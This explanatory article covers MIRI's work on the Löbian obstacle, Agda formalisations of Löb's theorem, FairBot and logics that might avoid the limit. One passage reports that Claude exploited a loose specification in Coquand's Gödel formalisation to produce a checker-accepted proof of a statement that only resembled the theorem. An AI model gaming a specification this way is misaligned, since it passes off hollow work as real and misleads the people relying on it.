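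This is hard to do well. For example, whether "Fin n", the type of numbers below n, is a type depends on whether the context contains a number called n. Contexts list types, types can mention terms, and every term has a type, so none of the three can be defined first. In *Can we formalise type theory intrinsically without any compromise?* (January 2026), almost ten years after MIRI's call, Chen, Nordvall Forsberg and Tsai were still looking for a formalisation that is convenient to work with. They also thought that a general foundation for mathematics "should certainly be able to represent its own syntax". MIRI had picked a problem that type theorists cared about for their own reasons, but a single new employee probably could not be expected to finish it.

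Typed syntax would also leave the verifier with as much checking to do as before. The suggester is untrusted and may supply any string of symbols, so the verifier must either build a typed term from that string or reject it. The benefit comes once the term is built, because no later part of the program can then treat a faulty proof as valid.

### Trying out ideas in code

In several statements, the researchers gave a simpler motive, which applies to HOL as much as to type theory. A pen-and-paper scheme may contain a gap, and a proof assistant rejects a proof with missing steps. Soares wrote that formalising an idea for reflection in code "helps vet the idea" and shows whether implementing it raises serious problems. Kumar and Fallenstein received a $36,750 grant from the Future of Life Institute for this kind of test. They proposed to build toy agents that use the known partial solutions,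 to find out whether all the details work out and how much effort that takes.

The researchers learned more about the effort implementation takes than about the theory. For example, the time their HOL reflection library needed grew faster than the number of definitions it had to handle, and a realistic agent needs a great many definitions. In an August strategy update, MIRI (2016) reported learning a lot about "implementation snags" but making no major theoretical breakthrough since late 2012, when Fallenstein came up with model polymorphism, the trust scheme that the HOL project implemented.

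Researchers also seem to have found the worst flaws in earlier schemes without formalisation. Fallenstein's 2013 note explains in ordinary prose why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence of theories is unsound, and the button example is an informal story. A proof assistant can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition of trust, but an agent that puts off pressing a button forever may still satisfy that definition. The people who write the definition have to notice that they would not want such an agent.

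Still, a machine-checked result is harder to dismiss than a sketch. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) treats the HOL paper as some evidence that a reasoner can trust another that reasons the same way, as long as their internal states differ.

### Nudging the people who build provers

Soares, who by then ran MIRI, wrote in September 2016 that the aim of this work was to nudge the program verification community towards tools for designing safety-critical systems that adapt and perhaps reason about themselves. He said that building an AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". He doubted that the community would produce such tools unprompted, and hoped that a working example of useful reflection would help, given that Gödel's theorems make the fully general kind impossible.

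MIRI's 2015 fundraising post gives an example of how ordinary engineers might use these tools. In a secure operating system, one component could verify the others. MIRI suggested that, with the right prover, this component could establish that it is safe to replace itself with a more powerful verifier. This is the same problem as approving a successor, and an engineer could want to solve it without having any interest in superintelligence.

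Provers may be moving in the direction that MIRI wanted, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with MIRI. In 2026, Amin called on logicians to develop a theory of programs that modify themselves under the control of a proof checker. Amin's design resembles MIRI's operating system in that even the rules for accepting a change can change, with permission from a checker one level up. But Amin's stated reasons for returning to the subject now are that proof checking has become practical at scale and that language models can propose modifications together with proofs. Amin cites Kumar's doctoral thesis on self-verification but none of MIRI's papers.

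### Why logic, and why then?

MIRI used formal proof only as a model. Soares wrote in the same comments that practical AI systems would "almost certainly not be logic-based". But an agent that reasons about its own code has to handle claims such as "this program outputs 7", and logic is the main tool mathematics has for such claims. MIRI was willing to switch to better tools once they existed, and was trying to develop some.

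Soares described a way of choosing problems that explains why descending trust didn't satisfy MIRI. Researchers imagine designing a safe AI with practically unlimited computing power, such as a computer the size of Jupiter, and look for steps that nobody would know how to take even then. A reviewer had suggested that an agent could start with enough reflection axioms for any finite number of successors. Soares agreed that this helps in a sense, but MIRI had no actual agent that needed a hundred generations of trust. It regarded the Löbian obstacle as a sign that something was missing from the best available models of abstract reasoning, and working around the obstacle would not reveal what that was.

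Kumar and Fallenstein approached the problem through formal methods, the field that produces machine-checked proofs about hardware and software. In a January 2017 talk, they called proofs about AI premature, because a proof needs a specification and it was still unclear what an AI's specification should be. They made an exception for reflective reasoning, which they thought formal methods could already help clarify.

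The exception makes sense because the problem of trust hardly depends on which property the successor has to preserve. In Kumar and Fallenstein's toy world, "safe" could mean only that a particular robot does not get destroyed. If a parent cannot trust its successor's proofs about something this simple, a better definition of safety won't help. But even a complete solution for the robot would not clarify how to specify a safe AI, and Kumar and Fallenstein ended their talk by asking for specifications.

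### What became of the post

MIRI had the money to hire a type theorist. Its summer 2015 fundraiser raised $632,011, well over the target for the project, which Jack Gallagher, a research intern, began working on. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists a meeting on "Self-Reference, Type Theory, and Formal Verification" in Berkeley on 1–3 April 2016, two weeks after the call went out. Eight people attended, including Fallenstein, Gallagher, Gross and Kumar.

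By August the advertisement was still open, but MIRI had made Vingean reflection a lower priority. It was less confident that it could find more easy results without progress elsewhere, for instance on logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one has neither proved nor refuted.

MIRI was already writing up a large advance on that subject: logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI had developed for assigning such probabilities, including to claims about the method's own future beliefs. In its review of 2016, MIRI (2017) called the method "surprisingly useful" for open problems about tiling. MIRI had expected limited progress on Vingean reflection that year and rated the actual progress modest to strong. It also said it would leave the type theory post unfilled for at least another six months while it took on other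 researchers, though Gallagher continued to make useful contributions.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) describes a broader change in its work on decision theory, which now used probability and fixed points where it had once used provability, because most of MIRI's progress on Vingean reflection had come from those techniques. The change was consistent with what Soares had written about switching tools, but it left MIRI less reason to hire someone to build self-referential provers. In 2022, MIRI added a note to the advertisement saying that it was not actively seeking to fill the role.

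Nobody involved in the type theory project seems to have published a retrospective, so its later history has to be pieced together from scattered remarks. *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018) names Fallenstein as one of three people whose ideas led to MIRI's new research, which included a search for alternatives to the way machine learning systems are trained. MIRI also kept some interest in type theory. Gross's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a summer as MIRI's "Type Theory Intern" in 2019, spent formalising type theories in proof assistants, and a research position there from February 2021, working on the theory of programming languages. When Filan interviewed Gross in March 2025, the subject was proofs about neural networks (*Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan, 2025).

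## What does Löb's theorem look like inside a dependent type theory?

In a dependent type theory, a proof of Löb's theorem is a program that takes a term of type □X → X, an interpreter for quoted programs of type X, and returns a term of type X. In the preprint *Löb's Theorem*, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein wrote this program in Agda in three ways, assuming less each time. The review copy is anonymous, but Gross's *Drafts* lists all three names and a submission to ICFP 2016, a functional programming conference.

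### A program that prints itself

The usual proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence about its own provability. The sentence can't refer to itself by quoting its full text, because the quotation plus the rest of the sentence would be longer than the sentence itself. Programmers face the same problem when they write a quine, a program that prints its own source code.

Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein give three solutions in Python. The empty program prints nothing, which is its source code. A slightly less silly program opens its own file and prints the contents. The useful solution has two lines:

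```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

T is a template, and `%s` marks a hole in it. `T % repr(T)` fills the hole with `repr(T)`, which is the template in quotation marks as it would appear in source code, and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. Since `\n` is a line break, the result is a line that defines T followed by the print command, which is the whole program. The template contains a copy of everything in the program except itself, and the program fills that gap with a quoted copy of the template.

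The same trick can produce a sentence. Suppose that Python had two more functions. □ takes the text of a type and returns the type of syntax trees of programs of that type, and Π(a, b) returns the type of functions from a to b. Then one could write:

```
def Lob(X):
    T = '(lambda T: Π(□(T %% repr(T)), X))(%s)'
    return Π(□(T % repr(T)), X)
```

The result, H, is the type of functions from syntax trees of a certain type to X, and the text `T % repr(T)` specifies that type. Evaluating the text applies the function in the template to the template itself and gives `Π(□(T % repr(T)), X)`, which is H again. So H is the type □H → X, or "if this sentence is provable, then X". If X is ⊥, H becomes "this sentence is not provable", the kind of sentence Gödel used.

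Löb's theorem has to be about provability, because the same argument about truth leads to Curry's paradox. Suppose we could write "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, then what it claims holds, so Santa Claus exists. But that conditional is what the sentence claims, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. The same reasoning would prove any other conclusion.

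A Python version of this sentence would replace □ with a function Eval that evaluates the text of a type. But that text contains a call to Eval on the same text, so the evaluation never ends. □ avoids the loop because it uses the text without evaluating it.

### Giving the language a meaning in Agda

The proofs are written in Agda and are about a small typed language. Its types and terms are ordinary Agda data, written in the typed style from the last section, so only well-typed terms exist.

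Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein show that the small language is consistent by writing an interpretation function, ⟦ ⟧, in Agda. It maps each type to an Agda type and each term to an element of the corresponding Agda type. It maps ⊥ to Agda's empty type, so a term of type ⊥ would give an element of the empty type, which is impossible if Agda is consistent.

This function is an interpreter for the small language and works at every type. Löb's theorem does not forbid it, because the function is written in Agda and not in the small language.

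The interpretation must also be local, meaning that it handles each constructor (a basic way of building a type or term) without examining the form of its arguments. A local interpretation turns A → B into the functions from ⟦A⟧ to ⟦B⟧, whatever A and B are. A non-local one might check whether A is ⊥ and, if so, use a type with a single element instead. Locality makes the language easy to extend, because the existing clauses still work unchanged when one adds a constructor. A clause that goes through a list of cases may have no case for the new constructor.

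### Löb's theorem as a primitive

The smallest version has two ways to build types, A → B and □A, and a single way to build terms. If f is a term of type □X → X, then Löb f is a term of type X. Löb's theorem is thus a basic rule of the language. The interpretation has three clauses:

- ⟦A → B⟧ is the type of functions from ⟦A⟧ to ⟦B⟧.
- ⟦□A⟧ is the type of terms of type A.
- ⟦Löb f⟧ = ⟦f⟧ (Löb f).

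The last clause interprets Löb f by applying ⟦f⟧ to Löb f itself. ⟦f⟧ is an Agda function that takes a term of type X and returns an element of ⟦X⟧, and Löb f is a term of type X. Agda accepts this definition, even though it looks circular, because the clause only interprets f, which is smaller than Löb f, and passes Löb f to ⟦f⟧ as syntax without interpreting it.

The whole development takes 12 lines, and Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein knew of no shorter self-contained, machine-checked proof that one may add Löb's theorem to a language. GallagherCommaJack had put a similar file online in *mini-lob* by August 2015. It also has quoted types and function application, and interprets Löb in the same way.

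The 12 lines show that if a typed language has a local interpretation of this kind, one can add Löb's theorem as a rule and the language stays consistent. It follows that no other rules one could consistently add in this way will contradict the theorem. The 12 lines do not derive Löb's theorem, and they do not show that it holds in every typed language, since F-omega has a self-interpreter.

The 12-line language is useless by itself. Its only rule for building terms needs an existing term, so the language has no terms and is trivially consistent. More importantly, the clause for Löb keeps working when the language grows.

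### No interpreter at every type

A slightly larger version adds ⊥ and a type ⊤ with one element, so the language now has at least one term. Three results then have proofs of a line or two of Agda each.

- **Soundness.** The language has no term of type ⊥. (This is what the first section called consistency.)
- **Incompleteness.** The language has no term of type □⊥ → ⊥, which would be a proof of its own consistency. If f were such a term, ⟦Löb f⟧ would be an element of Agda's empty type.
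- **No interpreters.** The language cannot have a term of type □X → X for every X, because ⊥ is one of the types.

The soundness result is a proof in Agda that the small language has no term of type ⊥. The incompleteness result shows that nobody can quote this proof as a term of the small language. If we added a new term for it, applying Löb to that term would give a term of type ⊥. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein therefore prefer to call such statements "true but inadmissible" rather than the usual "true but unprovable".

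One can see what goes wrong by trying to add an interpreter. Let Eval be a new term of type □X → X, and let ⟦Eval⟧ t be ⟦t⟧, as it should be for an interpreter. Löb Eval then has type X, and its interpretation unfolds like this:

⟦Löb Eval⟧ = ⟦Eval⟧ (Löb Eval) = ⟦Löb Eval⟧ = …

It never produces a value, so Agda would reject the definition.

The limit also affects ordinary computation. Terms of type □Bool → Bool exist, such as the function that ignores its input and returns true, but in a language with Löb none of them is a correct interpreter. Suppose Eval were correct at Bool, and let b be Löb applied to the function that runs Eval on a quoted Boolean and negates the result. The clause for Löb makes ⟦b⟧ equal to the negation of ⟦b⟧, but no Boolean equals its own negation.

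An agent that reasons in such a language can store its proofs as quoted terms, take them apart, combine them and quote them again. Its hardware can also run them, just as Agda can interpret the small language from outside. When the verifier has an actual proof of S(a), the statement that action a is good enough, it can check that proof and act.

The Löbian obstacle appears when a parent agent reasons about a proof it does not have yet. The parent has only a variable p of type □S(a), which stands for whatever proof its successor will find. It can write a program that turns p into a term of type S(a) only if it can already prove S(a).

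One could give the agent the interpreter anyway and accept the consequences. *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom* (Kavvos, 2017) describes a typed language that has both an evaluator □A → A at every type and Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A. Kavvos reads the axiom as a way to write programs with access to their own source code. Stephen Kleene had proved a theorem of this kind for untyped programs: for every program f that takes code as input, some program u behaves like f applied to the code of u.

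In Kavvos's language every type has a program. Quoting the evaluator at type A and applying Löb's axiom gives code of type A, and evaluating that code gives a program of type A that runs forever. Kavvos accepts this because the language is for computing, not proving theorems. It is still consistent in a weaker sense, since its rules do not make all programs equal. An agent could run all its quoted code in this language, but a program of type S(a) would no longer be evidence that a was good enough.

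### Deriving the theorem from a quine

The version with a Löb constructor shows that the theorem is safe to assume. To prove the theorem, Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein remove that constructor and assume self-reference instead.

Let φ(v) be a type that mentions a quoted type v. The new constructor makes a type Quine φ, together with programs that convert between Quine φ and φ(⌜Quine φ⌝) in both directions. Quine φ can therefore mention its own syntax tree. This corresponds to the Python program that opens its own file, because the language supplies the self-reference. The language also has functions, variables and ways to quote types and terms.

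Suppose f is a term of type □X → X. The derivation of a term of type X takes about a hundred lines of Agda, including the definition of the language, and has five steps:

1. Let H be Quine φ, where φ(v) is □v → X. The conversions give a program fromH of type H → (□H → X) and a program toH that goes the other way.
2. Write a program g of type □H → □X. Its input q is a quoted proof of H. Applying the quoted form of fromH to q gives a quoted proof of □H → X. Quoting q once more gives a quoted proof of □H. Applying the first of these quoted proofs to the second gives a quoted proof of X.
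3. Run g and then f. This has type □H → X.
4. Apply toH to the result. This gives a term h of type H.
5. Apply fromH to h, which gives a function of type □H → X, and apply this function to ⌜h⌝. The result has type X.

In words, H is "if this sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists". Step 2 shows that if H is provable, then so is Santa's existence. By the assumption f, if Santa's existence is provable, then Santa exists. So if H is provable, Santa exists. This is H itself, so we have proved H. Since H is provable, Santa exists.

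In the last step, h appears both as a program and as quoted data. The lambda calculus gets recursion in almost the same way, from the Y combinator, a term that applies a function to itself. Kavvos, crediting Samson Abramsky, notes that removing every □ from Löb's axiom leaves (A → A) → A, the type of the Y combinator. No program in a consistent language can have that type for every A, but the boxes keep Löb's version from making the language inconsistent.

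The derivation uses each of Löb's three conditions on provability. Steps 2 and 5 use the first by quoting finished terms (fromH and h). Step 2 also uses the second, by applying one quoted term to another, and the third, by quoting the variable q. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, 2025) presents a checked proof of the theorem that assumes the same three conditions and the diagonal lemma, which provides, for every formula φ(x), a sentence G equivalent to φ(⌜G⌝). The Quine constructor is a typed form of this lemma.

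The third condition holds because the value of q is already code, so the language can quote it. The language has no general rule A → □A, since an arbitrary value of type A need not come with source code. Type theorists also use an operator called "later", written ▶, which obeys a rule very like Löb's theorem, (▶P → P) → P. According to *Löb's Theorem* in the nLab, an online mathematics encyclopedia, the two operators usually satisfy quite different laws. Unlike A → □A, P → ▶P normally holds, so ▶ cannot simply be read as "provable".

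The interpretation of the new constructor, ⟦Quine φ⟧, is the interpretation of φ with the syntax tree of Quine φ plugged in, and both conversions become the identity function. Adding quines therefore keeps the language consistent. The derivation leaves open whether a type theory can build such a quine from more ordinary parts.

The aim of *Open technical problem* is to find a proof of Löb's theorem that refers to itself as a whole, the way a document can mention "this document", instead of using a sentence that is only about itself. People find that kind of self-reference more natural. The Agda derivation does not provide such a proof, because H is a sentence that is only about itself.

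### Building the quine from quotation

The third version drops the Quine constructor. It keeps a function repr, which adds a level of quotation to any syntax tree, and builds the self-referential sentence from a template, as in the two-line Python program.

In Python, the template is just a string, but here the template T needs a more specific type. T is a syntax tree for a type with a hole in it, and T's own type must specify what can fill the hole. We fill it with a quoted copy of T, so the hole must accept syntax trees that have a hole themselves. The type of those trees must specify what can fill their hole, which is again a syntax tree with a hole, and so on. The type of T would therefore be infinite if written out in full.

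Gödel avoided this problem because his codes are all numbers, and any number can replace a variable. The proof deals later with whether the number codes a well-formed sentence. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein wanted to keep the types, so they used a pair ⟨Γ, A⟩, where Γ is a context and A is a type in that context. All such pairs have the same type, whatever Γ is, so if the hole accepts a pair, the type of T is finite.

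Hiding Γ has a cost, because a program that receives such a pair can no longer tell from its type what kind of tree is inside. A function called cast therefore checks at run time. If Γ is the context with exactly the right hole, cast returns A, and otherwise it returns a dummy type. Let K(p) be the template with the pair p in its hole:

K(p) = □(cast p, with repr p in its hole) → X

Let k be the pair of the right context and the syntax tree of K, and let H be K(k). In H, the context in k is the right one, so cast returns the tree of K. Filling the hole in that tree with repr k gives the tree of K(k), which is the tree of H. So H is □H → X, and the rest of the proof can proceed as before. The proof never uses the dummy, but the definition needs it because cast has to return something for every pair.

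Besides repr and the pairs, the construction needs function types, syntax trees indexed by their types, a way to test whether a context is the expected one, and syntax trees for all of these. Any formalisation of dependent type theory that has them can prove Löb's theorem. The preprint contains only a sketch, and the code is in the accompanying files. The preprint's small language does not simplify expressions automatically, so the full proof is long and tedious to read.

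This is a much weaker assumption than a ready-made quine, but `repr` is still built in, as if it were provided by the compiler rather than written in the language.

### FairBot

Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein also formalise a case where Löb's theorem helps agents, instead of limiting them as in the cases so far. They follow earlier work by Barasz and colleagues on the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code.

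In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by informing. They then serve these sentences:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1 year each | A 3 years, B none |
| **A defects** | A none, B 3 years | 2 years each |

Whatever B does, A serves a year less by defecting, and the same is true for B. If both reason this way, they serve two years each when they could have served one.

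In the formal version, the players are programs called bots. A bot takes two pieces of code, its own and its opponent's, and returns a proposition that is true if and only if the bot cooperates. The type of bots must therefore refer to code for bots, which the Quine constructor makes possible. DefectBot always returns ⊥ and CooperateBot always returns ⊤. FairBot returns the proposition that its opponent provably cooperates with it.

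The preprint summarizes Löb's theorem as "If believing in something is enough to make it true, then it already is". Let C be the proposition that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. By the definition of FairBot, C is true exactly when C is provable. The implication □C → C is provable because it restates how FairBot works. By Löb's theorem, C is then provable too, so both copies cooperate and serve one year each.

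If each bot had instead run the other to see what it would do, each would have had to run a program that was running it, and neither would have finished. *Open technical problem* says more people should understand Löb's theorem in order to avoid this kind of endless simulation.

The two programs do not have to be identical. Let A be "the first bot cooperates" and B "the second bot cooperates", and suppose that □B → A and □A → B are both provable. Then:

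1. □A → □□A, by quoting once more.
2. □□A → □B, by applying the quoted proof of □A → B.
3. □B → A, by assumption.

Together these give □A → A, so Löb's theorem proves A, and B follows in the same way. All the boxes must refer to the same formal system, so the argument does not cover two bots that search for proofs in different logics.

FairBot does this without an interpreter at every type. It needs □C → C only for a single sentence C, and its own code makes that conditional true. A parent needs such a conditional for every action its successor might take, and the successor's code does not make an action good just because there is a proof that it is good.

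The earlier limit reappears when FairBot plays DefectBot. FairBot cooperates only if ⊥ is provable, so it defects if the language is consistent. We can prove in Agda that it defects, but no bot that reasons in the small language can, since the proof would be a term of type □⊥ → ⊥. A more suspicious bot that cooperates only with those it can prove will defect against DefectBot would therefore never cooperate with FairBot, even though FairBot does defect.

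The formalisation has some gaps. The bots return propositions, so a program that plays the game would also need a proof search that terminates. The preprint defines FairBot in a language with a general type of bots, but leaves the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself as an exercise. The proof in the appendix uses a simpler language, which takes Löb's theorem as a rule and has no general type of bots.

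### The quotation that the proofs assume

All three versions assume that the language can represent its own terms. Arithmetic doesn't need this assumption, because its codes are numbers, but one still has to define the provability predicate and prove that it satisfies Löb's conditions. Formalizations of this step in proof assistants give an idea of how much the short Agda proofs leave out.

Löb's theorem needs more than a formula that picks out the provable sentences, as Rosser's variant of the provability predicate shows. Bailitis and colleagues distinguish external provability predicates, which are correct about which sentences have proofs, from internal ones, which also let the system reason about those proofs. They defined a candidate internal predicate in an extension of Peano arithmetic with list functions and verified the first two conditions for it. They left the third, which the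 quine version gets from a single constructor for quoting a variable, to future work.

In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) used Lean 4 to build the standard provability predicate inside arithmetic and verify all three conditions for it, which gave them Gödel's second theorem. Their result covers theories that extend a fragment of Peano arithmetic with a restricted form of induction. Writing out formal proofs about formal proofs would have been impractical, so for most steps they showed that a statement holds in every model of the theory, which implies that the theory proves it.

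*Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) describes an Agda proof of about 50,000 lines, all written by Anthropic's AI model Claude. It proves the theorem for a simple arithmetic due to Church and assumes no unproved statements. Much of the difficulty lay in proving, within that arithmetic, facts about the codes of its own numerals.

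An earlier version of Coquand's project shows how easily such a proof can establish the wrong statement. It used a function that was supposed to list the codes of all theorems, but the function's specification allowed it to list other sentences too. Claude used this freedom to give a very short proof of a statement that looked like Gödel's theorem but had almost nothing to do with it. If the list may contain non-theorems, "0 = 1 is not on the list" no longer expresses consistency. Every step of the proof was valid, so Agda accepted it, and Coquand had to notice the problem himself.

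Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein could not have made this mistake, because they define □X as the type of terms of type X, and every such term is a proof. A reader of their code instead has to check which constructors they put in by hand, including repr and the types of contexts, types and terms.

Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein left removing these constructors as their main unfinished work. They wanted to give the small language inductive types, the general mechanism Agda programmers use to define data such as lists and trees. The language could then define its own syntax as a kind of tree, and repr would be an ordinary program that walks through a tree and builds its quotation.

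## Can a weaker or different logic avoid the limit?

Löb's theorem applies to systems that have enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs and that meet Löb's three conditions on provability. A different kind of system might therefore avoid the Löbian obstacle. Several people have proposed such systems, some with AI in mind and others for reasons internal to logic. To be usable by a parent agent, a system must let the parent approve a successor before the successor has found its proofs, and it must leave both agents enough mathematics to reason about the world.

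### Languages in which every program halts

In *On the Löbian obstacle* (2015), Miëtek Bak objected that MIRI's papers consider only systems at least as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA), without giving a reason. The papers mention weaker systems only in a footnote or in passing. Bak proposed agents that all use one consistent system and so trust each other's proofs. The system would be a typed language in which every program halts, and it would be able to prove its own consistency and be practical enough for everyday programming. Bak's candidates range from Church's simply typed lambda calculus to the calculus of constructions, the theory from which Rocq grew.

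If every program in such a language halts, the language is consistent. A proof of a contradiction would be a program of type ⊥. That program would halt with a value of type ⊥, but no such value can be built, so the program can't exist. It is easy to check from the rules of the language that ⊥ has no values. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that every program halts.

The same argument shows why a language with enough arithmetic can't prove that all its own programs halt. If it could, it could also carry out the easy last step and prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it would then be inconsistent, but we have just seen that it is consistent if all its programs halt. So no language with enough arithmetic can have both of the first two properties on Bak's list. The weakest candidates avoid this conflict only because they can't state the theorem that all their programs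 halt. Bak wasn't sure that an agent needs the second property, so the proposal might still work without it.

A draft called *Strongly-normalising agents* describes how Bak's agents would work. Each agent has a collection of accepted propositions, each with a program that proves it. The agent can find new proofs itself or receive them as messages, and since type checking always finishes, it can check any message. To accept a new proposition, the agent replaces itself with a successor with one more proof in its collection. The agent never loses a proposition this way, and it doesn't matter who found the proof. Bak offered these properties as versions of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirements.

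Bak's agents avoid the obstacle because they always have the proof itself. For any specific text p and sentence X, PA proves "if p is a proof of X, then X". If p is a proof of X, then PA proves X and therefore the conditional. If p isn't a proof of X, PA proves that it isn't, and the conditional again follows. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, calls this explicit reflection and credits Gödel with noticing that PA proves every instance of it. Löb's theorem limits a different statement, "if there is a proof of X, then X".

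A parent needs the second kind of statement because its successor's proofs don't exist yet. It could still build the successor and check each proof as it arrived, but then the successor could never act without the parent's approval. Bak's draft also requires a successor's program to score at least as well as the old program on the old agent's values. The draft ends before explaining how the agent could calculate that score for a program whose actions it can't predict.

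### Programs that interpret their own language

Brown and Palsberg's self-interpreters seem to challenge the limit more directly, because they appear to have the type □X → X for every X, which is the reflection principle that a parent lacks.

In 1991 Frank Pfenning and Peter Lee concluded that a typed self-representation of System F, a language in which functions can take types as inputs, "seems to be impossible". They could represent System F in the larger language F-omega, but representing F-omega required a still larger language. Brown and Palsberg's first self-representation, in *Self-Representation in Girard’s System U*, ended this regress by using System U, a language that can represent all of its own programs. But Girard had shown in the 1970s that System U is inconsistent as a logic. It has a program of every type, including ⊥, so an agent that used it could "prove" any action safe.

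F-omega is consistent, and all its programs halt. Most researchers thought this ruled out a self-interpreter, because of a standard argument. Suppose u(x, y) runs the program with code x on input y and always halts. Define p(x) = u(x, x) + 1, and let c be the code of p. Then p(c) = u(c, c) + 1 = p(c) + 1, which is impossible.

Brown and Palsberg, in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (2016), noticed that this argument doesn't carry over to typed code. In their representation, code for a program of type A has the type Exp A. The type system excludes the expression u(x, x), which uses x both as the code of a function and as an input to that function. A self-interpreter was therefore still possible, and they wrote one.

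Brown and Palsberg's result doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because their representation has syntax trees for programs but no separate syntax trees for types. A footnote to *Löb's Theorem* gives this explanation, which Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein worked out in conversation with Brown. The derivation in the last section needs a type H that is equivalent to □H → X. Building H requires quoting a type and mentioning the quotation in another type, but F-omega has no quoted types. There are two ways to write Löb's theorem as an added rule. Agda rejects one as a badly formed definition. The other requires a program that finds a fixed point of every function from X to X, which would make the language inconsistent.

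A program of type Exp X → X may also mean very little. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) satisfied Brown and Palsberg's definition of a self-interpreter with a trick that works in almost any language that has numbers and pairs. The "code" for a program is a pair consisting of a number that identifies the program and the program's value, and the interpreter just returns the value. Bauer admits that this abuses the definition, and says that Brown and Palsberg's own interpreter has good structural properties that this one lacks. But a parent would still have to check whether "code for a proof of X" already contains a value of type X. If it does, extracting that value is trivial, and a promise of such code is as hard to obtain as X itself.

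Everyday interpreters receive a string and check its types themselves. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) studies this case by giving all code the same type, whether or not the program is well typed. The interpreter must return an error value for an ill-typed program and the code of the fully simplified program otherwise. The paper also assumes a helper function that joins two pieces of code. Under these conditions the old argument still works, so F-omega has no such interpreter.

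A verifier is in a similar position, since the suggester may send it any string. Suppose that some F-omega program could turn every string that codes a function from numbers to numbers into typed code for that function, and reject all other strings. Running Brown and Palsberg's interpreter on the result would give u, the function that the standard argument shows can't exist. So F-omega can interpret typed code, but it can't produce typed code from every string that codes such a function. In any case, F-omega's types can't express the claim that a given action is safe, which is MIRI's objection to it.

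### Arithmetic with an axiom that says "I am consistent"

Dan Willard spent decades studying systems that prove their own consistency because they include it as an axiom. The axiom states, roughly, that no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this one. Such an axiom can be written for any system with enough arithmetic, using Gödel's methods of self-reference. Adding it to PA produces an inconsistent system, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the new system proves its own consistency. Willard looked for systems weak enough to stay consistent when the axiom is added.

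Some of these systems treat addition, but not multiplication, as a total function, meaning one that gives a result for all inputs. They can confirm that 6 is the product of 2 and 3, but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. This limits what they can prove about their own proofs. When we join two texts, their lengths add up, so the code number of the result is roughly the product of the two original codes. A system that can't prove that products always exist will therefore have trouble proving that two proofs can always be joined into a longer one, which is a routine step in Gödel's argument.

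The systems with total addition prove their own consistency only for semantic tableaux, a restricted style of proof that doesn't let one prove a lemma and then use it. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) reports that Willard also has systems that prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs, but these can't prove that every number has a successor. The paper also describes Pavel Pudlák's result that no consistent system with a computable list of axioms can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it extends Robinson arithmetic, a small fragment of PA with addition and multiplication but no induction. Pakhomov's own example is a set theory, and it is also weak.

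Besides consistency, a parent needs to know that particular claims about actions are true. Willard made some progress on this as well. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) includes a reflection principle for a restricted class of universal statements, which Willard calls very unexpected. A safety claim such as "the machine never does X" is a universal statement, so an agent might be able to use a similar principle.

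An agent would have trouble reasoning about expected utility in a system that can't prove that products always exist, because expected utility is a sum of products of probabilities and values. The results are also sensitive to how the logic is set up. In *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Willard (2020) found that the "I am consistent" axiom changes its meaning fundamentally if the instances of the law of excluded middle become logical axioms instead of theorems. Willard never claimed to have defeated Gödel's theorem and wrote that it "will admit no full-scale exceptions".

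### Acting on what is assertible

Nik Weaver kept the arithmetic and changed the agent's grounds for action. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* adds a predicate, Ast, to an arithmetical system S. Ast(A), read "A is assertible", means that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting A. Ast is specified by its axioms and isn't defined through any particular formal system. One axiom, called capture, is A → Ast(A). Another is that if A(n) is assertible for every n, then so is "for every n, A(n)".

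Weaver's logic leaves out the release principle, Ast(A) → A. It also lacks the law of excluded middle for sentences that mention Ast. To see why, let L be the sentence "L is not assertible".

1. If L were true, capture would make L assertible, which is what L denies. So L is false.
2. By capture, "L is false" is assertible.
3. With release, Ast(L) would imply L. Since L is false, L would not be assertible. But that is what L says, so L would be true as well, a contradiction.
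4. With excluded middle, either L is assertible or it isn't. If it is, then L and its negation are both assertible, and so is a contradiction. If it isn't, then L is true, which step 1 has ruled out. Either way we would have to conclude that a contradiction is assertible.

Without these two principles, the argument stops harmlessly at step 2. Weaver then adds an axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. The system can then show line by line that every line of any proof is assertible, so it proves that every theorem of the whole system is assertible, including those that use the new axiom. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the conclusion is □A → Ast(A), not □A → A.

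The agent also follows the rule that whenever A would justify an action, Ast(A) justifies it too. Suppose the agent wants to build a spaceship, and a trusted program reports finding a proof that the ship won't explode. The agent can conclude that the ship's safety is assertible, and it may go ahead without reading the proof. The rule also applies when the agent knows that either the ship is safe or there is a proof that it is safe, but doesn't know which. A simpler rule that treats a proof that a proof exists as good enough doesn't cover this case, but this rule does because both possibilities make the ship's safety assertible.

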